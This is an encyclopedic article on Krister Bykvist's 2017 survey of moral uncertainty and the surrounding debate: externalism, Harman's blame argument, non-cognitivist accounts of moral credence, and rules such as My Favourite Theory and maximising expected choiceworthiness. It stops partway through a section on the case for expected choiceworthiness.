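# Krister Bykvist's 2017 Survey Article "Moral Uncertainty"

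## The article and the question it asks

Krister Bykvist's *Moral uncertainty* (2017) is a survey article about how people should act when they are unsure what morality requires of them. The eight-page article appeared in March 2017 in *Philosophy Compass* (volume 12, issue 3), a journal of short overviews of philosophical research. Bykvist is a professor of practical philosophy at Stockholm University and also works at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. The survey is easy to confuse with two later works of the same title, Bykvist's 2019 entry in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* and the 2020 book Bykvist wrote with the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord.

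Bykvist writes in the abstract that decision-making under empirical uncertainty, where people are unsure about matters of fact, has a large literature with a long history, but that "surprisingly little has been written" about moral uncertainty. He adds that philosophers have only very recently begun to study its nature and its effect on decisions systematically. The survey addresses the main problems that moral uncertainty raises and critically examines some proposed solutions. This account draws on the abstract, not the full text, so the arguments it discusses come from other works, some of them Bykvist's own.

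### Two kinds of uncertainty

Bykvist has since used animals to illustrate the difference between empirical and moral uncertainty. Someone who doesn't know whether shrimps can feel pain is empirically uncertain, and in principle more biological research could remove that uncertainty. But even if they knew all the relevant facts, including exactly what each animal feels, they might still be torn about killing an animal when a person would gain only a little from its death. This remaining uncertainty, which is about basic moral questions rather than the facts, is moral uncertainty.

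Expected utility theory is the usual modern theory of choice under empirical uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains it with a case from Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, can give one of three drugs to a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Utility measures how much reason there is to bring about an outcome. Suppose it is 100 for a cure, 90 for relief alone and −100 for death. If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has an expected utility of 90. Jill should therefore prescribe A, although she knows that one of the other drugs would do the patient more good.

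Jill is uncertain only about the drugs, not about whether a cure is good or a death is bad. Moral uncertainty is doubt about those value judgments, and it is not obvious that the same arithmetic still works, because the numbers would have to come from moral theories that disagree with one another.

MacAskill and colleagues use their own example to introduce the small vocabulary philosophers use to describe decisions under moral uncertainty. Alice has £20, which she can spend on a pleasant restaurant meal or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all of this, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether she must give the money away or may spend it on dinner.

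Alice's *credence* in a moral theory is her degree of confidence in it, from 0 (none) to 1 (certainty). For example, she might have a credence of 0.3 in a strict theory that requires her to donate and 0.7 in a lenient one that permits either choice. MacAskill and colleagues do not think that people have such exact figures in mind, and their argument does not depend on the exact values. They also leave open whether the credences that matter are the ones a person actually has or the ones the person ought to have given the evidence. A "theory" can be a complete system such as utilitarianism or a single contested claim, such as the claim that killing is no worse than letting die.

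The *choiceworthiness* of an option is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, according to a given moral theory. On the strict theory, the bed nets are more choiceworthy than the dinner. MacAskill and colleagues generally count an option as permissible only if no alternative is more choiceworthy, so on the lenient theory the two options are equally choiceworthy. They treat acts beyond the call of duty separately, since there a merely permissible act may have a better alternative. Some theories only rank options, while others also support at least rough judgements of how far apart the options are, such as that one is slightly more choiceworthy than a second and much more choiceworthy than a third. Much of the later dispute concerns this difference, because two rankings alone don't allow us to weigh a large wrong on one theory against a small wrong on another.

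In these terms, the question is what a person should do, given a set of options, their credences in various moral theories, and the choiceworthiness of each option under each theory.

Bykvist's abstract uses "should" twice in posing the question, and only the second is qualified by "morally". If both meant the same thing, the answer would trivially be that you should do what you morally should do, whether or not you know what that is. MacAskill and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by calling one option more *appropriate* than another if a rational and morally conscientious agent with the same options and beliefs would prefer it. In this literature, a morally conscientious agent is someone whose preferences follow the values that the moral views they find plausible assign to their options. Some philosophers deny that there is any such standard beyond what you morally should do.

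### The debate before the survey

Bykvist's remark about how little had been written holds for modern philosophy, but Catholic theologians long debated the closely related question of what a believer may do when Church authorities disagree on a moral matter. MacAskill and colleagues trace the discussion from Bartolomé de Medina in 1577 through Blaise Pascal's *Lettres provinciales* of 1657 to Alphonsus Liguori in 1755. The best-known dispute was between the Jansenists and the Jesuits in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Jansenists held that one ought to avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong. The more permissive Jesuits held, for instance, that one may act if the principle permitting the action is at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Both camps proposed rules for acting on moral probabilities, as the modern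 literature does with better tools for handling probability.

Philosophers slowly returned to moral uncertainty towards the end of the twentieth century, at first mostly in writing about abortion. James Greenwell published "Abortion and Moral Safety" in 1977. Edward Gracely argued in 1996 that the judgements of different ethical theories cannot be compared, and concluded that a person should follow the theory they find most probable.

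Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) treated moral uncertainty as a general subject. Lockhart argued that moral philosophers had failed to address how people decide under moral uncertainty, adapted decision theory to the task, and applied the result at length to abortion. He concluded, among other things, that people should sometimes act against what they feel is morally right. A review of the book, *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*, introduces its main principle through Peter Singer, who has long argued against eating meat and for giving more to famine relief. Many readers remain unpersuaded by Singer but may well still have some doubt about whether eating steak is wrong, while hardly anyone worries that eating tofu curry or sending money to Oxfam might be. A person could take that doubt into account without first deciding whether Singer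 is right, which is a large part of the approach's appeal.

In "Rejecting Ethical Deflationism" (2006), Jacob Ross defended a version of the expectation-based approach, on which one weighs how much is at stake on each theory by one's credence in it. The paper is also an early source for the worry that a theory in which one has very little credence can determine a decision if enough is at stake on it. Andrew Sepielli's "What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do" (2009) suggested comparing stakes across theories by starting from points on which the theories agree. In 2014, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman instead defended My Favourite Theory, the rule that one should act on the moral theory in which one has most credence. This rule doesn't require comparing stakes across theories.

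By then, sceptics had also published objections. Brian Weatherson argued in 2014 that an agent guided by beliefs about what is right, as such, cares about the wrong thing. Elizabeth Harman argued in 2015 that if moral beliefs settled what a person ought to do, moral ignorance would excuse wrongdoing, which Harman thinks it does not. Brian Hedden objected in 2016 that no rule sensitive to moral beliefs could overcome the problem of comparing theories. Also in 2016, months before the survey appeared, MacAskill proposed treating moral theories that merely rank options like voters in an election.

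Bykvist had been part of this debate for some years. In two papers, from 2009 and 2012, he and the philosopher Jonas Olson raised a problem for non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are attitudes such as approval or desire rather than beliefs that can be true or false. If a moral judgement is not a belief, it is hard to explain what it means to be more or less certain of it. Two other papers, from 2011 and 2014, dealt with knowingly doing wrong and with uncertainty about value in environmental ethics.

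Even in 2020, MacAskill and colleagues counted "only one book and fewer than twenty published articles" that dealt with the topic at length in modern times. The one book must be Lockhart's. Their count is not independent support for the abstract, since Bykvist is an author of both, and it depends heavily on what "at length" excludes. But it looks about right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, in its section on moral uncertainty, cites seventeen works dated between 1977 and 2016, including Lockhart's book and a doctoral thesis, and about a dozen more from 2018 to 2022. An encyclopedia's selection is only a rough measure of a field, but the pace clearly increased just after Bykvist's survey.

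### The survey, the 2020 book and later readers

The book Bykvist co-wrote three years after the survey does not list it in the acknowledgements or the bibliography. The book's record of its sources therefore gives no support to treating the survey as a first sketch of it. In the acknowledgements, MacAskill and colleagues name four other earlier papers by Bykvist. The third part of chapter 1, on why moral uncertainty deserves to be taken seriously, draws "to some extent" on the papers of 2011 and 2014, and chapter 7, on cognitivism and non-cognitivism, is based on the two papers with Olson.

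Most of the remaining chapters have other origins. Chapters 2 to 6, 8 and 9 rest in part on MacAskill's doctoral thesis, which cited unpublished work by Ord. In Chapter 2, the authors argue for maximising expected choiceworthiness, which means choosing the option with the highest choiceworthiness on average, weighting each theory by one's credence in it. That chapter is largely a version of a paper by MacAskill and Ord.

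The 2020 book's omission of the survey may mean very little. A survey mostly reports and assesses other people's arguments, and authors have no strong reason to cite one when they can cite the arguments directly. The omission does not show that Bykvist changed his position between 2017 and 2020, though it does make the book poor evidence for what the survey contains. Bykvist and his two co-authors defend expected choiceworthiness as their default rule in the book, but the survey's abstract does not indicate whether he favoured that rule, or any other, in 2017.

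Bykvist has continued to recommend the survey as further reading, but others have used it unevenly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, for example, does not list it. Apart from the joint book, the only work by Bykvist it lists is a 2020 handbook chapter on consequentialism, ignorance and uncertainty, which it recommends on whether the standards for acting under uncertainty are moral or rational.

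The survey appears among the references of Makins's *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how a person's own desires should enter into decisions under moral uncertainty. Makins, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, opens by describing "something of a boom" in work on the subject, whereas Bykvist had reported neglect eight years earlier. Makins cites Lockhart, Ross, Sepielli and Bykvist for proposals that treat the problem as one of rational choice, but the Bykvist work cited there is the 2014 paper on environmental ethics, not the survey.

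## Whether moral uncertainty exists and bears on what one should do

Philosophers have challenged two assumptions behind work on moral uncertainty: that a person's doubts about morality affect what they should do, and that moral judgements come in degrees of confidence. People can have credences in moral theories only if the second assumption is true.

There are good reasons to have such doubts. MacAskill and colleagues point out that ethics is difficult, thoughtful people disagree about it, and people are generally overconfident. In the psychological research they cite, people who called themselves 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Nobody can check basic moral beliefs in this way, so MacAskill and colleagues have to assume that the overconfidence extends to ethics, though it would be surprising if it did not.

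### The externalist reply

The simplest view is that people should do what morality requires, even when they are unsure what that is. If utilitarianism is true and requires them to give their money away, they should do so even if they doubt utilitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view *externalism*, on which what one ought to do depends on the true moral principles and not on one's beliefs about them. Its defenders include Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden, who arrives at it from doubts about comparing theories. They accept that uncertainty about ordinary facts matters, so Jill should still prescribe the safe drug, but they deny that moral uncertainty matters in the same way.

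In a later essay, Bykvist answers externalism with a restaurant case. A diner who takes only two moral views seriously is choosing between a meat dish and a vegetarian one.

| | Common-sense morality | Vegetarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Meat dish | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Vegetarian dish | Permissible | Permissible |

The vegetarian dish *dominates* the meat dish, meaning it is at least as good on every view considered and better on at least one. By ordering meat, the diner would risk doing wrong for no moral gain. Bykvist thinks it is reasonable to order the vegetarian dish even if vegetarianism is false. This conclusion doesn't depend on the diner's exact credences or on comparing how much is at stake on the two views.

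Real choices often lack such clear dominance. Bykvist notes that the dominance disappears if the diner hates the vegetarian dish and has some credence in ethical egoism, which gives great weight to one's own well-being. It may also disappear if the diner has some credence in total utilitarianism, since buying meat from animals whose lives are barely worth living could add to total well-being. But one clear case is enough to be a problem for externalists, who have to say that if vegetarianism is false, there is no sense in which the diner should avoid the meat.

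MacAskill and colleagues add a case in which the best choice is certain to be wrong. A doctor has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. The whole vial would restore the human to a welfare level of 50 or the chimpanzee to 100, and giving each half would bring both to 49. The doctor thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. Splitting the drug achieves 49 instead of 50 on one view and 98 instead of 100 on the other, so it is slightly wrong on both. Giving the whole vial to either patient risks a serious wrong. It seems that the doctor should split the drug, yet she knows that this is not what she ought to do according to the true theory, whichever it is, so "ought" must have a second sense.

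They also suppose that the doctor could pay $5 to learn what she would believe after long moral reflection. Intuitively, she should pay. But on either view, paying is worse than doing the right thing immediately, so an externalist has trouble explaining why she should pay.

### Weatherson's charge of fetishism

Weatherson objects to the motive behind moral caution. As later writers report it, the argument is roughly this:

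1. Someone who acts on their moral uncertainty is moved by the thought that an act might be right or wrong as such.
2. A good person is moved by the things that make acts right or wrong, such as another person's suffering, and to care about rightness as such is a kind of fetish.
3. So a good person would not be guided by a rule that responds to moral uncertainty.

Philosophers call the first kind of concern *de dicto* and the second *de re*. The usual example is Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, an escaped slave, but does not do so, out of compassion. Many readers admire Huck for this, although he thinks he is doing wrong.

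The second premise is the weak one. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person can care both about particular things, like promises and suffering, and about whether their acts are right. Someone who cared only about the particular things would have no motive to change when they discovered a moral mistake. Huck's story shows at most that beliefs about rightness shouldn't be a person's only guide.

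Weatherson also concedes that avoiding an act because it might be cowardly, or might be free riding, is not fetishistic. This weakens his position, because someone unsure whether machismo is a virtue or a vice could then reasonably avoid an act that would express it. That person would be acting on moral uncertainty, though about what is vicious rather than what is wrong.

### Harman's argument from blame

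Harman (2015) gives a seemingly stronger argument, with two premises, in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*. Harman uses "uncertaintism" for the view that a person's moral credences help determine what they should do.

1. If uncertaintism is true, being certain of a false moral view excuses the wrongs that the view requires.
2. Being certain of a false moral view does not excuse them.
3. So uncertaintism is false.

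The first premise depends on a link between blame and what a person should do given their state of mind. Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to believe is a cure, but it is poison. Given her beliefs, she does what she should, and she is not to blame. Harman generalises that people are blameworthy for an act only if, in this subjective sense, they should not have done it. Since certainty is the limiting case of moral confidence, uncertaintism implies that someone certain of a false moral view should do what that view requires, and is therefore blameless for doing so.

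Harman supports the second premise with cases. Max works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its finances. Gail, a gang member, sincerely believes that she must avenge a killing by murdering a member of another gang who had no part in it. Both know that they are killing innocent people, which Harman thinks is enough to make them blameworthy.

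One could reply that Max and Gail are to blame only for forming their beliefs carelessly. Harman thinks this understates their guilt. Ethics is also hard enough that people can think about it seriously, listen to the arguments and still reach terrible conclusions. Anne's ignorance of the poison is enough to explain her innocence, so her case does not show that moral error excuses. On Harman's account, people are blameworthy when they act wrongly because they care too little about what in fact matters morally.

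Harman instead defends *actualism*, the view that what people should do usually depends on the true moral theory and their beliefs about non-moral facts. In one example, Bob has promised to teach his daughter to drive, having already taught her twin brother. After hearing some conservative speeches, he has a 10% credence that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong and a 90% credence that refusing would be wrong, though less seriously. If the wrong he fears is grave enough, a cautious rule favours refusing. Harman says that Bob should teach her anyway, and that his daughter could rightly resent a refusal.

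This case is a problem for anyone persuaded by the restaurant example. In both cases, someone guards against a moral view they may not accept, but vegetarianism is a respectable view and the one that tempts Bob is not. Our intuitions about caution seem to depend partly on how credible we find the view ourselves. That gives some support to Harman, or at least to the view that only reasonable doubts count. Harman rejects that weaker view, arguing that Max and Gail would still be blameworthy even if the testimony of people around them had justified their beliefs.

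### Sepielli's replies

Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies that the *epistemic probability* of a moral claim is what matters, not the agent's credence in it. Epistemic probability is the probability people mention when they express their credences. Someone takes an umbrella because there is a chance of rain, not because they have a credence in rain. Credence and epistemic probability can differ. Bob has a 10% credence that women should not drive, but Sepielli puts the probability of this claim at about zero, so Bob has no reason to refuse.

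This deals with Bob's case, but Sepielli says openly that "zero" expresses Sepielli's own credence, so the verdict no longer depends on how things look to Bob. This is a drawback, because much of the appeal of theories of moral uncertainty was that they offered advice based on each person's own perspective.

Harman grants that there is a sense of "should" that depends on moral beliefs alone, but finds it as uninteresting as the question of what Nora should believe about the age of the earth if she goes only by what her friend Tom says and ignores the scientists. Sepielli's other reply is that this "should" picks out a person's best attempt at doing what they have reason to do. Someone who doesn't know which theory is true can't try to do right by following the rule "act on the true theory".

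Harman also argues from bad reasoning. Mary mistakenly believes that a certain way of reasoning is good, and this does not make its conclusions ones she should believe. Sepielli agrees that thinking so doesn't make it so, and separates two orders of subjective rightness. The first depends on the true moral theory and the probabilities of the facts, the second on the probabilities of the theories. Sepielli thinks they have no common measure and need none, because people who are certain of a theory simply follow it, and people who are not have to move up to the second order. (They may then be unsure of the rule they find there, which threatens a regress.)

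By the end, the two disagree mainly about which question is worth asking, and less about what is true. Sepielli says much the same. Harman's cases show that acting well by one's own moral beliefs is not always an excuse, but this is compatible with a theory of moral uncertainty.

### Podgorski's two presents

In *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* (2020), Podgorski argues against externalism without relying on judgements about blame. In one story, an honest angel who knows what is good brings Heloise a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. In a second story, an equally knowledgeable and honest devil brings her a box and tells her that something very bad will happen if she opens it. It seems obvious that Heloise should open the angel's box and leave the devil's shut.

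In each story, she then hears a squeal and learns from it that the box contains one of two imaginary creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. She divides her credence equally between two theories of value. On Theory A, which is true, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On Theory B, the values are reversed. She therefore thinks the two creatures are equally likely to be in the box.

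An externalist who maximises expected value uses these probabilities and the values of the true theory. Opening the angel's box then has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, while leaving it shut has a value of 0. The externalist would therefore advise Heloise to leave it shut, although she knows for certain that opening it would be better. Changing the numbers does not solve the problem, because her factual uncertainty is the same in both stories. Any view based only on that uncertainty and the true theory must give the same advice about both boxes, and that advice will be wrong for one of them.

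Most existing rules for moral uncertainty fail here too, because they treat factual and moral uncertainty separately. But Podgorski shows they are easy to repair. For each theory, Heloise should use the probabilities she would have if that theory were true. If Theory A is true, the angel's box must hold an azzip, and if Theory B is true, it must hold a buzzip. Opening it is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1, while opening the devil's box is worth −2.

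An externalist could try a similar repair, using only the probabilities Heloise would have if the *true* theory were true. Podgorski replies with a case about Huck and his friend Tom. Huck is confident that property rights are inviolable, while Tom correctly believes in hedonistic utilitarianism, on which only pleasure and suffering matter. Tom proposes stealing a book that they believe contains all the moral truths. He will be pleased if the book supports utilitarianism and will go on a rampage if it doesn't. Huck expects the book to contradict utilitarianism, so he expects the theft to be wrong and to cause suffering. Under the repaired externalist rule, he should still steal the book, because it will please Tom if utilitarianism is true. It is hard to see what sensible motive Huck could have for stealing it.

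Externalists could also hold that uncertainty about moral truth is never rational, but this is implausible if ethics is as hard as Harman says. They could instead accept the verdict about the angel's box and call Heloise's concern for goodness as such a fetish. Podgorski answers that one can retell the stories with concerns about fairness, cruelty or respect, which are hardly fetishes.

However, the argument applies only where beliefs about facts depend on beliefs about value, as when you expect to find a wise friend volunteering for whichever cause is worthiest. It shows only that moral beliefs sometimes matter to what one should do, and Podgorski does not claim to have answered Weatherson and Harman.

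### Which "ought" is at issue

In his later essay, Bykvist describes two ways to understand the "ought" of moral uncertainty and does not choose between them. It could be a subjective moral ought, which takes account of a person's beliefs, including their beliefs about what they objectively ought to do. Or it could be the ought of rationality. In that case, we can ask what a morally conscientious agent would rationally do, but there is no further question about what they morally ought to do, even subjectively. Bykvist cites his own 2014 paper for this reading.

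Bykvist illustrates the preferences of a morally conscientious agent with a choice between a museum and a spa. If John Stuart Mill was right that some pleasures are higher than others, the museum is worth 10 and the spa 2. If only the quantity of pleasure counts, the museum is worth 4 and the spa 5. The agent prefers the museum on the first view and the spa on the second, but the first preference is stronger because the difference in value is greater. These preferences and the agent's credences can then be used as inputs to ordinary decision theory.

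The choice of reading matters most for Harman's argument, which concerns a moral "should" that is closely linked to blame. Rationality has no such link. Max may act rationally given his convictions and still be entirely to blame, so Harman's first premise fails on the second reading.

The drawback is that what is rational for people depends on what they care about. Harman imagines Bill, who has moral credences but no interest in morality, and observes that moral caution seems to apply to him too. MacAskill and colleagues reply that if Bill takes a grave moral risk, he acts as no conscientious and rational person with his credences would, and so falls short of a virtue. Max does rather well by that standard. They accept this kind of result because they distinguish how well a person's preferences fit their moral beliefs from whether those beliefs are true, so Max can be conscientious and still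 do something terrible. This seems right, provided that nobody treats conscientiousness as an excuse.

### Whether moral judgements come in degrees

All of this assumes that people can be more or less confident in a moral judgement, an assumption that causes trouble for non-cognitivists.

Michael Smith set out the difficulty in 2002. A moral judgement varies in *certitude*, or how sure a person is of it, and in *importance*, or how much value or reason it attributes to something. The two vary independently. You might be nearly sure that bodily pleasure has moderate value but unsure whether autonomy has great value. But a desire seems to have only one strength, which could represent certitude or importance but not both.

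Resistance to changing one's mind can't represent certitude, because someone may move from one firm opinion to another with each newspaper they read. It also doesn't help much to represent importance by a desire and certitude by a desire to have that desire. If a demon threatened your family unless you desired to keep every promise, you might badly want to have that desire without being any surer that you should keep every promise.

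James Lenman and Michael Ridge instead combine desires with beliefs. For Lenman, to judge that lying is wrong is roughly to want to follow the wishes of an improved version of yourself, and to believe that this improved self would want you not to lie. The strength of the belief gives certitude, and the strength of the improved self's desire gives importance. Bykvist and Olson object that this account captures only doubt about what the improved self would want, which is a factual matter. You could be sure of that and still wonder whether those wishes are a guide to what is right.

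Ridge tries to fill this gap by making certitude also depend on how strongly you want to follow the ideal adviser, relative to your other desires. Bykvist and Olson reply that falling in love would then make you less sure of your moral views by strengthening other desires. Ridge recognises that if he used absolute strength instead, depression could wipe out your moral certainty by weakening all your desires.

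Another solution to Smith's problem builds on Mark Schroeder's analysis of the judgement that murder is wrong as an attitude of *being for* blaming for murder. Schroeder added the extra layer to solve the Frege–Geach problem, the difficulty of explaining what moral words mean inside complex sentences if their role is to express attitudes. Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that any non-cognitivism with a chance of solving that problem can also solve Smith's. In his proposal, the degree of being for represents certitude and the degree of blame represents importance. Someone who is sure that tax evasion is a minor wrong is strongly for blaming people weakly for it.

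Bykvist and Olson replied in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, and chapter 7 of the 2020 book develops their objections. Depression could weaken the attitude of being for too. A utilitarian might be certain that murder is wrong but not be for blaming murderers, because blame does no good. People can also be surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than that they should maximise happiness, and it is unclear how the strength of a belief could exceed that of an attitude like being for. Schroeder suggests treating ordinary belief as a form of being for as well, which would avoid this last problem, but he acknowledges that this has many drawbacks.

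Another problem is that credences have a maximum of 1, while desires have no obvious maximum. Sepielli sets the maximum at being for either blaming or not blaming for an act, which corresponds to certainty that the act is either wrong or not wrong. Anyone less than certain that breaking promises is wrong would then prefer "blaming or not blaming" to blaming, and it is hard to say what this preference would lead them to do.

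These objections apply only to particular theories, and MacAskill and colleagues do not claim that non-cognitivism can never succeed. On two later proposals, the missing structure comes from conflicts between attitudes. Makins (2021) proposes in *Attitudinal Ambivalence* that moral doubt is ambivalence, the degree to which someone holds conflicting attitudes towards the same thing. This at least distinguishes a person torn between strong approval and strong disapproval from one who is indifferent.

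Robinson and Steele (2022), in *Moral uncertainty, noncognitivism, and the multi‐objective story*, compare moral uncertainty with a decision that has several moral objectives. In a simple version, each objective has a weight and each option has a score on each objective. The weights could serve as credences and the scores as choiceworthiness, which gives the non-cognitivist two separate quantities. This looks like the more promising reply to Smith, but the non-cognitivist still has to distinguish a person who is sure that both liberty and welfare matter from one who is unsure which of them does, since each person might give the two objectives equal weight.

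## Rules for choosing when unsure which moral theory is true

People who accept that their moral doubts matter still need a way to decide what to do given those doubts. Most of the debate has been about three rules for determining when an option is appropriate.

- *My Favourite Theory*: an option is appropriate if and only if it is permissible according to the theory in which the agent has most credence.
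- *My Favourite Option*: an option is appropriate if and only if no alternative is more likely to be permissible.
- *Maximising expected choiceworthiness*: an option is appropriate if and only if no alternative has a higher expected choiceworthiness.

As a formula, the expected choiceworthiness of an option A is:

EC(A) = p(T₁) × CW₁(A) + p(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + p(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

Here p(T₁) is the agent's credence in theory T₁, and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of A according to T₁.

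Bykvist's example of choosing between the museum and the spa shows how the rules differ. The scores below are his, and the credences are added here.

| | Mill's hedonism (credence 0.4) | Quantitative hedonism (credence 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Museum | 10 | 4 |
| Spa | 2 | 5 |

My Favourite Theory selects the spa because quantitative hedonism, the more credible theory, ranks it higher. My Favourite Option also selects the spa, which has a 0.6 chance of being the right choice. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness selects the museum, which has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, compared with 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8 for the spa.

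The museum has the higher expected value even at much lower credences in Mill's view, as long as the credence exceeds one ninth. It is better by 8 points if Mill is right and worse by 1 point if he is wrong, so it comes out ahead whenever 8p > 1 − p, where p is the credence in Mill's view. The other two rules recommend the spa until p reaches one half. All of this assumes that a point on one theory equals a point on the other.

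### The case for My Favourite Theory

In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) observes that many people already follow something like this rule. They call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians, and try to follow that theory.

Gustafsson and Torpman's 2014 defence gave My Favourite Theory better support. The rule doesn't need a way to convert one moral theory's units of value into another's, which moral theories don't usually provide. Gustafsson and Torpman also argued that the rule keeps a person's choices consistent over time. Someone who always follows one theory can't be led through a series of swaps that leaves them worse off by their own standards, unless the theory itself permits this, in which case the problem lies with the theory rather than the rule.

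The usual objection to My Favourite Theory is that it ignores stakes. Suppose you have a 49% credence that the members of some animal species have moral standing, and you could bring a human a very slight benefit by doing these animals massive harm. Under My Favourite Theory, you should harm the animals, which seems reckless. Gustafsson and Torpman can reply that "massive" and "slight" here compare stakes across theories, and they think we have no basis for such comparisons.

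Other objections don't depend on such comparisons. The rule to follow the most credible theory gives no answer when two theories tie. Letting the agent follow either one has odd results. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, John is evenly split between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view, so he could appropriately sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman block this by ruling out a tied theory if the agent has violated it more recently than its rivals. They also use less credible theories to decide when the favourite theory permits more than one option, so a diner whose favourite theory permits both dishes should still order the vegetarian one. These repairs work, but they make the rule much less simple.

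A harder problem is how to count theories. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a non-consequentialist theory, and can kill one person to save ten. My Favourite Theory requires her to kill. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, and she gives each a credence of 0.3. Both versions still require her to kill, but the non-consequentialist theory now has her highest credence, so My Favourite Theory forbids it.

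Gustafsson and Torpman answer that two theories count as one only if you are certain never to face a choice in which they disagree. This way of counting is definite, but it divides a person's credence very finely. In another case from MacAskill and colleagues, Tracy is 98% confident in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. She doesn't know exactly how much more, so she spreads this credence evenly over 98 versions that differ only in rare cases, giving each 1%. The remaining 2% goes to utilitarianism, which is therefore her favourite theory. If all 98 versions favour an equal distribution of some resource and utilitarianism favours an unequal one, on this approach she should choose the unequal one.

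Gustafsson doesn't think this refutes the rule. If the verdict seems wrong because the unequal distribution is almost certainly impermissible, the objection relies on something like My Favourite Option, which has its own problems. If it seems wrong because the versions of prioritarianism belong together, then there is a non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. This is a fair reply, but nobody has yet supplied such a grouping.

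### Gustafsson's retraction

Gustafsson nevertheless gave up the rule in 2022, because of a case involving future moral learning. An agent has a credence of 0.5 in each of two theories. She knows that a new paper contains a compelling argument for one of them, but not which one. When she reads it, her credence in the theory it supports will rise to 0.6. (Gustafsson leaves the size of the rise open, and the argument works as long as her credence stays below 0.75.)

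She will then have to choose between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option is worth 4 on both theories. The risky option is worth 5 on the theory the paper supports and 1 on the other. Under My Favourite Theory, she should take the risky option whichever theory the paper supports, since that theory will be her new favourite and will rank the risky option higher.

She can evaluate this policy before she reads the paper. If the first theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the paper supports it, because her credences treat the argument as evidence. On that theory, always taking the risky option has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always taking the safe option is worth 4. The same calculation applies if the second theory is true. So she can see in advance that My Favourite Theory will lead her to a plan that is worse in expectation on every theory she takes seriously.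 She doesn't have to compare the two theories to see this, so the problem can't be dismissed in the way the objection about stakes can.

She could avoid this outcome by choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it. But Gustafsson points out that she would then have to ignore the new moral evidence, and it is hard to see why her credences at one moment should govern everything she does later. My Favourite Theory also does worse according to both theories in a more complicated version, where a separate random event sets the stakes. If the new credence is 0.6, it scores 5.3 rather than 6. This version avoids the possible objection that it is contrived for the paper's conclusion to determine what she can choose.

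My Favourite Option fails in the same way, because the risky option has a 0.6 chance of being right whenever she has to choose. Gustafsson argues that the problem affects any rule that avoids comparing theories, unless the rule lets options that are no longer available influence the choice.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids this problem at any fixed exchange rate between the theories. After a paper supporting the first theory, the risky option has the higher expectation only if one point on that theory is worth more than two points on the second. After a paper supporting the second theory, it has the higher expectation only if one point on the second is worth more than two on the first. These conditions cannot both hold, so the rule never recommends the risky option in both situations.

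This is why Gustafsson now thinks maximising expected choiceworthiness may be the best rule available, even though he still regards the exchange rates as arbitrary. Applying an arbitrary rate consistently at least keeps a person's choices coherent. He also leaves open that rationality may require certainty in a single moral theory, but admits that this doesn't help anyone decide which theory to be certain of.

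### How My Favourite Option produces a cycle

My Favourite Option handles Tracy's case well because it adds up the credence of all 98 theories that favour the equal distribution. It has its own difficulty in a case with three options and three theories, where each theory has a credence of one third.

| Ranking | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
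| Worst | C | A | B |

If only A and B are available, A is right on theories 1 and 3, so it has a two-thirds chance of being right. Between B and C, B has the same chance because it is right on theories 1 and 2. Between C and A, C has the same chance because it is right on theories 2 and 3. The rule therefore recommends A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Someone who follows My Favourite Option can end up worse off on all three theories. Suppose she has A and can swap it for C, then C for B, and then B for A. Each swap involves a small loss on every theory, but too small a loss to change the theories' rankings. My Favourite Option requires her to make every swap, so she ends up with A again after three losses. Majority voting can produce cycles in the same way. Gustafsson notes that a weaker rule, on which only a very high probability of wrongness counts against an option, makes the cycles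 rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, My Favourite Option is also sensitive to how we divide up options. For example, giving to charity might have a 60% chance of being right and keeping the money a 40% chance. If we list two charities separately, and each has a 30% chance of being the right one, keeping the money becomes the option most likely to be right. My Favourite Option therefore has a version of the problem that made My Favourite Theory look worse.

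### The argument from empirical uncertainty

The problems with these rules don't show that maximising expected choiceworthiness is correct. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord remark that philosophers often treat it as the default but have offered little positive argument for it. Their main argument is that we should handle moral and factual uncertainty in the same way.

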